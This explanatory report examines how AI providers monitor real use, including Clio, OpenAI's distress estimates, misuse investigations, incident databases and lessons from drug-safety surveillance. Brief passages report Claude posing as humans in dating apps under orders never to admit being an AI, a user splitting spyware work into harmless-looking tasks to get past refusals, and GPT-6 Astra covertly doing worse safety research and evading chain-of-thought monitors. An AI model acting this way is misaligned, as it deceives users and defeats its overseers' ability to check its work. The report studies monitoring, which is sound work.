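Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio put 94 percent of them in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. But the accuracy figure applies only to topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original study did not validate Clio for judging the model's behavior or the user's emotions, which safety teams often want to know about.

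Clio can also reveal mistakes in the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average score with how often the classifiers had flagged it. The two mostly agreed (correlation 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Because this method treats Claude's scores as correct, it can't find mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

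When a group looks suspicious, a few authorized employees can read the conversations and investigate the accounts. Their leads come from the company's own detection tools, partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page. Anthropic explained in February 2026 that investigators link accounts through shared traces, such as internet addresses and patterns in the technical data attached to requests. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve detection.

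The last source is feedback from users, which helped Anthropic find the faults in Claude but misled OpenAI before the GPT-4o rollback. People can complain only about problems they notice, and someone who gets wrong but reassuring medical advice may be satisfied with it. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, conclude that complaints and reports of serious events are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor the use of AI in health.

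### How many users are in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so the percentages can be roughly converted into numbers of people.

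| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Drop in bad replies on difficult test cases | Drop in bad replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 89% | 65% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 61% | 65% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 94% | About 80% |

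The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs. The last two columns compare a new version of GPT-5 with the one before it. (The test column follows from OpenAI's scores. For suicide and self-harm, for example, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77 to 91 percent, so the share of bad ones fell from 23 to 9.)

To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides defining signs of distress and good replies, had outside clinicians review them, and applied them to real conversations. A red-teaming contestant could pretend to be suicidal and get a terrible answer, which would be worth knowing, but no number of such attempts would reveal that more than a million people a week were having conversations about suicide. Because of this work, OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before releasing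 a model.

Usage data also let OpenAI check whether its fix had worked outside the lab, which no public exercise has done. For two of the three signs, the improvement was smaller in real use than on the difficult test cases.

All of these figures come from OpenAI, which warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even a perfect copy of one clinician's judgment would often have differed from another's. The 1.2 million figure also doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because many of those people were presumably in distress before they opened the app, and some may have got good help there. To know whether ChatGPT made things better or worse, researchers would need to compare these users with similar people who did not use it.

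### Why rare behavior is hard to count

OpenAI's announcement does not give the error rates of the system that found these users, and for something this rare, small errors matter enormously. An invented example shows why. Suppose that 0.15 percent of users are in crisis, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Out of 100,000 users, the results would be:

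| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | 999 | 1,134 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 98,851 | 98,866 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 flags are correct, or about 12 percent. The classifier is quite accurate, but it wrongly flags 1 percent of the people who aren't in crisis, and those false flags far outnumber the people who are in crisis. If the provider automatically sent every flagged user a crisis message, about seven out of eight recipients would not need it.

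The provider also can't take the share of flagged users, 1.13 percent, as its estimate of how many are in crisis. It has to correct for the errors. If p is the true share and F the flagged share, then

F = 0.9p + 0.01(1 − p), so p = (F − 0.01) / 0.89

With F at 1.1335 percent, this gives the right answer of 0.15 percent. But suppose the classifier flags 0.9 percent of ordinary users while the provider still believes the figure is 1 percent. The formula would give 0.04 percent, about a quarter of the true figure. If the classifier flagged 1.1 percent of ordinary users instead, the formula would give 0.26 percent. Staff can check a sample of the flags by hand to see how many are right, but they can't learn from that sample how many people the classifier missed.

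OpenAI describes the same tradeoff and accepts some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. The percentages in its announcement are therefore best read as order-of-magnitude estimates. They are still useful, because a company should respond very differently to a thousand people in crisis than to a million.

### Misuse spread over many accounts

Some misuse shows up only across multiple conversations. In 2024, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

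Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a much larger case. An app studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles were Claude posing as a person, with instructions never to admit being an AI. The studio hired real people for tasks Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these AI personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep talking.

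The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and the deception wasn't visible in any conversation because it depended on what the studio told its customers elsewhere. A contestant at a public event could have shown that Claude will play a romantic character, but many legitimate apps ask it to do that. The victims couldn't report the fraud to Anthropic either, since they didn't know they were talking to Claude.

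In another case from the report, a user in Iran was building software to spy on people. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller, harmless-looking tasks and spread them over several sessions. A contest that scored each conversation separately would have recorded the refusals but might well have missed that the smaller tasks added up to spyware.

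Monitoring can also reveal a campaign by its volume. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of secretly using Claude's answers to train its own models, a practice known as distillation. At its peak, the campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI tied over 15,000 accounts to a similar campaign. No red-teaming contest could have detected this activity. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying their models, so they are not neutral judges of how much harm it does.

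Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical misuse, so they can't show how common misuse is or how much of it goes undetected. They show that monitoring can catch misuse late. By the time Anthropic banned the dating-app accounts, thousands of people had been talking to invented partners. One subscriber had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Banning that account stopped further work with Claude, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working.

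### Harm that builds up over time

A person's relationship with a chatbot can last for months, and the worrying part may be how it develops. OpenAI explains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a request can look harmless alone but mean something quite different from a person who showed signs of distress in an earlier conversation. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time won't connect the request to that earlier distress.

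OpenAI uses what it calls safety summaries to help ChatGPT respond to risk that builds up across several conversations. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations if there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says it does not use them for general personalization. In tests that imitated this kind of risk, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others.

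Those gains are hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't give the starting levels. An improvement of 50 percent could mean going from 40 to 60 safe replies in every hundred, or from 60 to 90. The tests also used conversations written to imitate high-risk situations, so they can't show how many real users the notes have helped. Graders gave the notes 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, which suggests some contained mistakes.

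Contestants can't become dependent on a chatbot in an afternoon, but published usage data are not much better at showing how dependence grows. OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment covers a single week, so it doesn't show whether the same people appear each week or whether they are getting worse. Clio's research studies each take a new random sample, so they don't follow anyone over time either. Anthropic considers this a privacy protection and would reconsider its privacy rules before allowing studies that follow the same people.

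### What the logs leave out

Conversation logs rarely show what happened to the person afterward. OpenAI investigated a scam network in Cambodia after a tip from WhatsApp, and estimated from the scammers' own messages that the network might have contacted hundreds of people. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that some conversations mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars, but that OpenAI couldn't verify this. Similarly, a provider can see what medical advice its chatbot gave but not whether the patient got better. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues treat tracking health outcomes as a long-term ideal, and expect the separation of data between organizations to hinder it.

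Propaganda is easier to track because it is posted publicly. When OpenAI banned two groups of accounts that probably originated in China, it found many of their posts on X and saw that hardly anyone had responded, according to its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

Even then, the provider may see only a small part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with social media posts written by ChatGPT to promote a supposed research institute. The articles on the institute's website were not written with OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that investigators checked had been copied from elsewhere. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports on another Russian operation, whose recruits in Latin America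 apparently did real research without knowing who employed them. In both cases, investigators discovered the larger operation through its use of AI, which would not have been possible if the group had written its own posts.

Much of the traffic is also off limits. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, and Anthropic did the same in its 2026 studies. For safety investigations, the company also runs Clio on some of the traffic that reaches Claude through its programming interface, but it leaves out certain accounts, including trusted organizations whose contracts forbid it to keep their data. These contracts protect trade secrets and patient records, but they can also hide misuse. Anthropic lists abuse of zero-retention terms among the ways that users linked to hostile states avoid its controls. Providers also cannot monitor models that people download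 and run themselves.

A provider can't always tell from a conversation what the user intends. Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, apparently for medicine, in state-backed programs that might also have had military uses. Its biological classifier let most of the work through by design, and a stricter one would also have blocked legitimate drug research. Anthropic concluded that providers can't safely offer the most powerful biological capabilities without knowing who the user is.

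Monitoring can also miss problems its designers didn't expect. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed GPT-6 Astra covertly doing worse work on some safety research. OpenAI had reported in an earlier safety overview that models of this class could evade monitors that read their chain of thought, mainly in tests that instructed them to do so. Deliberate attacks on the monitors revealed that weakness, so red teaming is useful for testing monitoring.

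Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is no use for spotting a single example of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues say it also can't prove that a behavior is absent. Red teamers are still needed to look for very rare failures.

### Who gets to look

A provider that chooses what to measure and publish may be tempted to focus on what it has already improved. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that a few companies hold most of the data on real use and often study their own questions.

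Anthropic had just tried to loosen its control over the data by letting teams from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR design their own studies with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the questions and received only group descriptions and counts, never the conversations. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential business information, and details that would help people break its rules, but the teams were otherwise free to publish unflattering results.

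The arrangement let outsiders influence what Anthropic looked for. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. A public exercise built around trick questions would not show what kinds of work people delegate.

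But Anthropic chose the partners, paid for the runs and had the final say over which data to share. It withheld or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the open-ended groups in each study, mostly to avoid publishing ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. It also removed one whole question from the Oxford results because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading groups. That may have been right, but nobody outside the company could check the decision against the conversations.

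The results of these studies depend heavily on wording. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when there isn't any. Clio's instructions also encourage Claude to describe harmful behavior plainly, so it might label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data will also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore strongly advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories instead. Researchers could test their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats, and check the results by reading the conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

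### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs that they may have told nobody else, and many would be horrified to learn that a company was analyzing what they wrote. Agreeing to terms of service is weak evidence that they accept this analysis. A system that can pick out everyone who has mentioned suicide could just as easily pick out everyone who has discussed an abortion or a protest, and a government might demand the list. False alarms make the intrusion worse. In the invented example, 999 of the 1,134 people whose conversations a reviewer might read were not in crisis. If people expect their conversations to be reviewed, some of those who most need to talk may keep quiet.

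Anthropic's main reply is that people can learn about users in general without reading about any particular person. Clio strips out private details, drops small groups and shows analysts only summaries. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no group that revealed private information. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. They identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source program. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially in future studies.

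In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) questioned Clio's privacy protections and attacked a local copy of the system, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover that person's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, and was almost always right when confident. Automated privacy checks failed to catch major leaks. The attack worked on a smaller share of conversations when the system analyzed more of them at once. The researchers did not try it on Anthropic's live system.

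The two sides disagree about how realistic such an attacker is. Anthropic considers the attack possible but so difficult that the effort would far outweigh the reward, partly because it publishes a study's dates only afterward. Annamalai and colleagues reply that letting in outside researchers and publishing the results gives more people the means and the motive, and that the Imperial audit did not consider this combination. They want formal guarantees, meaning mathematical limits on how much the published results can reveal about any one person. Tamkin and colleagues consider such guarantees difficult to apply to written summaries, though at least one system, Urania, offers them. Until Anthropic adopts something similar, it would be safer to describe Clio's results as hard to trace to individuals than as anonymous.

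Aggregation and minimum group sizes also address only part of the objection, because Anthropic turns off some of these protections when it uses Clio for safety. In those runs, it keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check and lets staff trace results back to accounts, because it can't ban a scam network without knowing which accounts belong to it. The remaining safeguards are strict limits on who can see the results and a rule against punishing anyone based on Clio's groups alone. Innocent material still gets swept up. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian team building software for attack drones, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work.

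The same difficulty is more personal with OpenAI's safety summaries, because a note about someone's suicidal thoughts is useful only if the system can connect it to that person. Keeping such notes for only a limited time reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Public exercises raise fewer privacy concerns because contestants know that the organizers are recording them and can invent a patient instead of describing their own illness. A company could reasonably decide to test some sensitive subjects mostly with volunteers and keep fewer records of real conversations about them. But it would then know less about how often its chatbot fails people who raise those subjects in earnest.

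## What do incident databases catch, and why can their counts mislead?

Incident databases raise fewer privacy concerns than chat logs because they consist mostly of published news. People can also compile them without the provider's cooperation, so they can record harms that the provider never noticed or would rather not discuss.

### How the databases collect and sort events

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post to the AI Incident Database, which is run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Human editors decide whether each submission describes harm or near harm involving an AI system, and they file all reports of the same event under one incident number. By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers had reached 1828. Most submissions come from a fairly small group. When *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* examined the database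 earlier that year, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866.

The OECD's automated monitor uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the events into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from about 18,935 around November 10, according to an earlier copy of the OECD page. In less than four weeks it added about 725 entries, 40 percent as many as the AI Incident Database has collected in its whole history.

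Much of that difference comes from what each database accepts. Of the 17 newest entries in the OECD's list on December 5, 11 were hazards. They included speeches by Bill Gates and the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, and Tesla's plans for self-driving cars. Two were about the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, reportedly caused by investors' fears about AI and encryption, although no AI system had broken any encryption. A single entry covered AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. Counting entries therefore gives the Bitcoin story twice the weight of the fraud.

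The MIT incident tracker uses language models to classify reports already collected by the AI Incident Database on five scales, including severity of harm and type of risk. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check of these labels against two human reviewers, who each read the same 10 incidents. The reviewers' agreement on severity scored only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models agreed with the reviewers' final joint verdict at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard.

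The models had more trouble assigning the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, and four of the eight did worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model reached the human level on all five scales. But they had revised the instructions using the same 10 incidents, so the result still needs to be confirmed on new incidents, which MIT plans to do. For now, a chart of "severe" incidents over time depends heavily on which person or model rated them.

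### One incident, from the news to the databases

On the evening of October 20, 2025, a student named Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when an AI gun detection system made by Omnilert flagged his empty Doritos bag as a possible firearm. Armed police arrived, handcuffed him and carried out a search. ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025) reports that school safety officials had quickly determined there was no weapon, and that county officials wanted to know why he was handcuffed anyway.

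The AI Incident Database filed the event as Incident 1250 and attached three news reports. The entry's title calls the alert an "alleged false positive", and the database's *Taki Allen* page lists the student as the person harmed. The OECD's monitor has an entry dated October 24, and a language model wrote its summary and classification. OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025) attributes the handcuffing directly to the faulty alert, and its summary leaves out that school staff had found no weapon.

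Because of that omission, a school that read only the summary might try to prevent a repeat by looking for a more accurate detector, when it might help more to make sure police hear at once if staff find nothing. The news reports also describe the alert differently. In The Guardian's *US student handcuffed after AI system apparently mistook bag of chips* (2025), the system contacted the local police, while the CBS News report in the AI Incident Database describes a warning to school leaders. Both may be true, but an entry built from news reports can't be clearer about the cause than those reports are.

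### Harm that nobody would find with a prompt

Allen never used the gun detector. A contestant might well have gotten it to mistake a bag of chips for a gun, but would not have learned how the school and the police would respond. Public exercises test the AI system, but many failures in incident databases involve the organization using the system or people who never chose to deal with it.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Many are allegations, including one that Maryland police arrested and detained Kimberlee Williams after a facial recognition lead. A test of the software could show how often it picks the wrong face, but not whether officers would look for other evidence before making an arrest.

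In another entry, scammers reportedly used an AI-generated image of a couple's missing puppy to ask them for money for a vet. No contest judge would count an ordinary picture of a puppy as a failure, because the harm came from sending it to the owners of a lost dog. In a third entry, Google's alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey, so millions of people did not get an urgent warning. Users don't prompt that system, and its failure was a missing warning during a rare event.

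Reports from people are useful even to companies with complete records of their own systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of failures in generative AI cloud services, which found that people reported 38.3 percent of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest.

Testing can also cause incidents. As of mid-November, the highest-numbered entry concerned AI agents that Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, was evaluating in late October. The agents tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated members of its staff. Epoch says it had not approved the first of these events or been warned of it.

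### Why a count is not a rate

The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton's earlier roundup, and then 148 between May and July. Over the next three and a half months, its numbers rose by another 210. These increases alone do not show that AI is becoming more dangerous.

Atherton, who edits the database, warns against reading the entries this way. At least 15 of the 148 incidents from the summer involve Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed manipulated videos around its election and searched back through the local news for earlier cases. The search recorded events that the international press had mostly ignored, but it doesn't show whether Kosovo has more of them than its neighbors.

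*A pragmatic classification framework* identifies four problems with raw counts, including the lack of agreement on what to count. The researchers looked for cases in 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database, three of which described general patterns rather than single events. A language model's estimate of the cases behind the 12 entries ranged from 10,014 to 110,025, mostly because of two of those three. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries, but three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

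People also tend to treat missing data as an absence of harm. For an event to enter a database, someone has to notice the harm, recognize that AI was involved, keep a record and tell somebody who will publish it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If half of all events got through each of these six steps, only 1 in 64 would reach the database. A shocking chatbot reply in English has a good chance of being included. The framework's example of an event with a poor chance is a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, since individual applicants may never learn why the bank rejected them.

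The remaining two problems are growing use and uneven reporting. Suppose a database records 100 incidents involving a chatbot in one year and 200 the next, while use grows from 10 million conversations to 40 million. Recorded incidents have doubled, but the rate has fallen from 10 to 5 per million conversations.

Even that conclusion assumes that the database picked up the same share of incidents in both years. In general,

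recorded incidents = use × incidents per use × share recorded

Say the database recorded 10 percent of incidents in the first year. There were then really 1,000 incidents, or 100 per million conversations. The second year depends on how much attention the press was paying:

| Share recorded in the second year | Actual incidents | Actual rate per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 25 |
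| 10% | 2,000 | 50 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 100 |
| 2.5% | 8,000 | 200 |

With exactly the same database entries, the chatbot could have become four times as safe or twice as dangerous.

The framework handles this bias by comparing trends, because a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. But press attention changes. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. The databases can also influence the coverage they collect. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline saying a "study" had found that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

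The researchers needed an estimate of use to turn the framework's chatbot counts into a trend, and the databases couldn't supply one. They estimated the number of US chatbot users, applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and multiplied the result by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's tests. By this method, relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those with a bad reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so total harm increased even though the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60 to about 33 percent.

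The fall in harm per use is less well established than it sounds. Because the researchers applied the same 0.15 percent to both years and to every company, all of the improvement comes from OpenAI's test scores for its own models. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for those tests, so the totals are probably too high. The researchers give a weight of only 59 percent to the conclusion that harm per use is falling while use grows. The incident databases hardly affected the result.

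### Self-driving cars, where a rate is possible

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving if, for example, an airbag deploys or someone goes to the hospital. The framework's researchers counted 537 qualifying crashes of autonomous vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that these vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, using an industry association's figures and milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, had posted on X. Crashes rose 1.9-fold but miles driven rose 3.3-fold, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles.

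The mileage for 2025 is uncertain because the researchers had to guess Waymo's share of all autonomous driving. They had two figures, 49 and 68 percent, and averaged the results. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 per million miles using only the lower share and about 7.5 using only the higher one. The rate fell in either case, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which share is right.

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, so a news-based database can be checked against better records. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database with the state's collision reports. The database never had more than four new incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The monthly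 counts were barely correlated (0.12), and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't strengthen the correlation much.

The researchers also used a formula based on an idea from epidemiology to assign each month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The phases based on the database matched those based on the state's records in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Some of the mismatch comes from comparing different cars, since the 75 incidents included Teslas under human supervision and a few vehicles outside California. But even for the same cars, crashes that make the news probably would not follow the same pattern as ordinary collisions.

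Abraham and colleagues found that the number of database incidents stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while the rate per million miles drifted downward. They take this as a sign that the incidents result from more driving rather than worse driving. The data are too limited to establish that the rate declined, since a trend at least this strong would appear about 27 percent of the time if the rate were not changing.

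They are more hopeful about human judgment. By reading the reports, they identified the main turning points as the arrival of Waymo's early test cars, the launch of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. This is a sensible way to use a database, although they already knew what had happened. In a fairer test, a panel would try to spot such a change as it happens.

For deepfakes, the same study had no measure of use comparable to mileage, so it substituted a count of how many programmers had starred eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars measure interest in the tools, not how many fakes people make, so the researchers treat the result as a description of reporting rather than risk.

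Waymo can calculate its own crash rate because it knows how far its cars have driven. The company reports that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Waymo has an obvious interest in a favorable result, and the result depends on which human drivers its cars are compared with.

An injury rate leaves out problems other than injury crashes. The AI Incident Database has entries for a Waymo car that reportedly blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, and for other Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway construction zones in two states. Incident databases are good at recording events like these, which nobody would think to count until someone reported them.

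Chatbots have no such arrangement. Providers know how many messages their systems handle but don't have to publish the figure, and the law requires them to report only a narrow range of serious AI incidents. Drug-safety agencies also receive reports without reliable figures on use, and they have developed methods for working with such weak evidence.

### Do database entries lead to corrections?

The AI Incident Database exists so that people can learn from past failures and prevent new ones. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) made the largest recent attempt to see what happens after an incident. They began with 1,365 entries in the database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, impersonation, misinformation and other deliberate misuse. They then used software to search the reports for keywords showing whether the organizations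 involved had taken the steps that nine provisions of European law and US guidance call for, such as monitoring a system or withdrawing it.

In 57.5 percent of the incidents, the search found signs that someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system. By comparison, almost no repairs are on record after public exercises. But most of the withdrawals came after the harm and in response to outside pressure. Only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5 percent, came to light through an organization's own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest.

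In the study, 87.5 percent of the internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3 percent of the others. This comparison is partly circular. The software judged whether an organization had monitored its system partly by how the incident came to light, so a company that found its own problem was already close to passing. Mumtaz and colleagues also acknowledge that companies with good monitoring may be better run generally. And when a company finds a fault and quietly fixes it, there is usually no news story, so the 5 percent figure probably understates how often internal monitoring works.

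The keywords are a crude measure too. The study reports that 92.7 percent of the incidents lacked a response plan, based on a search for words about remedies and corrections. If more than half of the systems really had been withdrawn, one would expect such words in more than 7 percent of the cases. The word "suspended" in a news story might also refer to an employee rather than a system. The researchers did not compare the software's coding with the judgment of legal experts, but they list this as future work.

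They also did not test whether a database entry had caused any of the withdrawals. That would have required comparing similar incidents with and without entries, or at least checking that the corrections came after the entries. In most cases the news story probably created the pressure, and the database recorded it afterward. The Baltimore County officials who called for a review of the gun detector were responding to the handcuffing of a student, and their demand was already in the news reports that the database collected.

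Entries can also arrive late. One in the AI Incident Database (2026) concerns a Florida pastor who was hospitalized with a blood clot in both lungs in July 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly discouraged seeking treatment. The resulting lawsuit is dated July 21, 2026, and the editors created the entry nine days later, a year after the hospitalization. OpenAI could have found the conversation in its own records much sooner if it had known to look. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents, while the typical delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

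A database entry that comes too late for one victim may still help someone else avoid the same mistake, and there is demand for this information. In the classification framework's survey of 44 people who work on AI risk, 42 said they would use trend data from incidents if they could trust it. Compliance staff at financial companies said they relied on news links that colleagues shared. It is less clear what people would do with better data. The winner of the 2024 DEF CON contest based a useful test on a past incident, but got the idea from a news story and not from a database.

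## What can drug-safety surveillance teach, and where does the comparison fail?

In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without safety testing. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) traces modern US drug regulation to this disaster. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a drug goes on sale. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required companies to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about adverse reactions. The second law added to the first, so a company that has run good trials must still report adverse reactions after its drug goes on sale.

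### Why medicine doesn't rely on trials alone

A clinical trial compares people who take a drug with similar people who take something else, usually assigning them at random. It is a much more careful test than a red-teaming contest, but it still misses a lot. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, point out that studies before approval generally include no more than 3,000 people. These studies often leave out the very young, the old, and patients who have other illnesses or take other medicines. Even if none of 3,000 people has a certain reaction, its true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, according to the statistical rule of three.

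The best-known example is rofecoxib, a painkiller that the FDA approved in May 1999 and Merck sold as Vioxx. Merck had tested it in eight trials with about 5,400 osteoarthritis patients, more than usual, but the typical patient took part for only about three and a half months. In these trials, heart attacks and strokes were about as common with rofecoxib as with the comparison treatments.

Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR, to see whether rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and excluded people who took aspirin for their hearts. The results, published in November 2000, showed that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. But 0.4 percent of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those taking naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart, which the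 trial could not rule out because nobody in it took a placebo. Merck kept selling the drug and added the finding to its label in April 2002.

A third trial, APPROVe, settled the matter. It tested whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the colon, and 2,586 people took either the drug or a placebo for up to three years. Those taking rofecoxib had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 person-years, compared with 0.78 in the placebo group. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004.

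These rates also explain why the early trials missed the problem. If 3,000 people took the drug and 3,000 took a placebo for three and a half months, each group would add up to 875 person-years. You would expect about 13 events with the drug and 7 with the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in The Lancet in 2005 that rofecoxib had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They could make that estimate because they knew roughly how many prescriptions pharmacies had filled (about 107 million) and could multiply that use by the extra risk.

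The Vioxx case suggests that collecting reports is not enough. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame a painkiller. Two randomized trials revealed the harm, though Merck had designed both to answer other questions. Merck withdrew the drug almost four years after one of those trials, VIGOR, was published, so slowness to act on the evidence contributed to the delay as much as difficulty detecting the harm.

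A public exercise gives each participant far less time than these trials did. The shorter time matters a great deal when the harm comes later and could have had another cause, but it matters little when a failure shows up in a single reply.

### From a suspicion to a withdrawal

Balendran and colleagues describe most of the steps by which regulators look for harm once a drug is on sale:

1. A patient, clinician or manufacturer reports a suspected reaction. The report gives details such as the dose, the batch number and any other medicines the patient was taking.
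2. Staff code the report with a shared dictionary of medical terms called MedDRA, so that different descriptions of the same reaction end up under one heading.
3. Software looks for pairs of drug and reaction that turn up more often than expected. Such a pair is called a signal.
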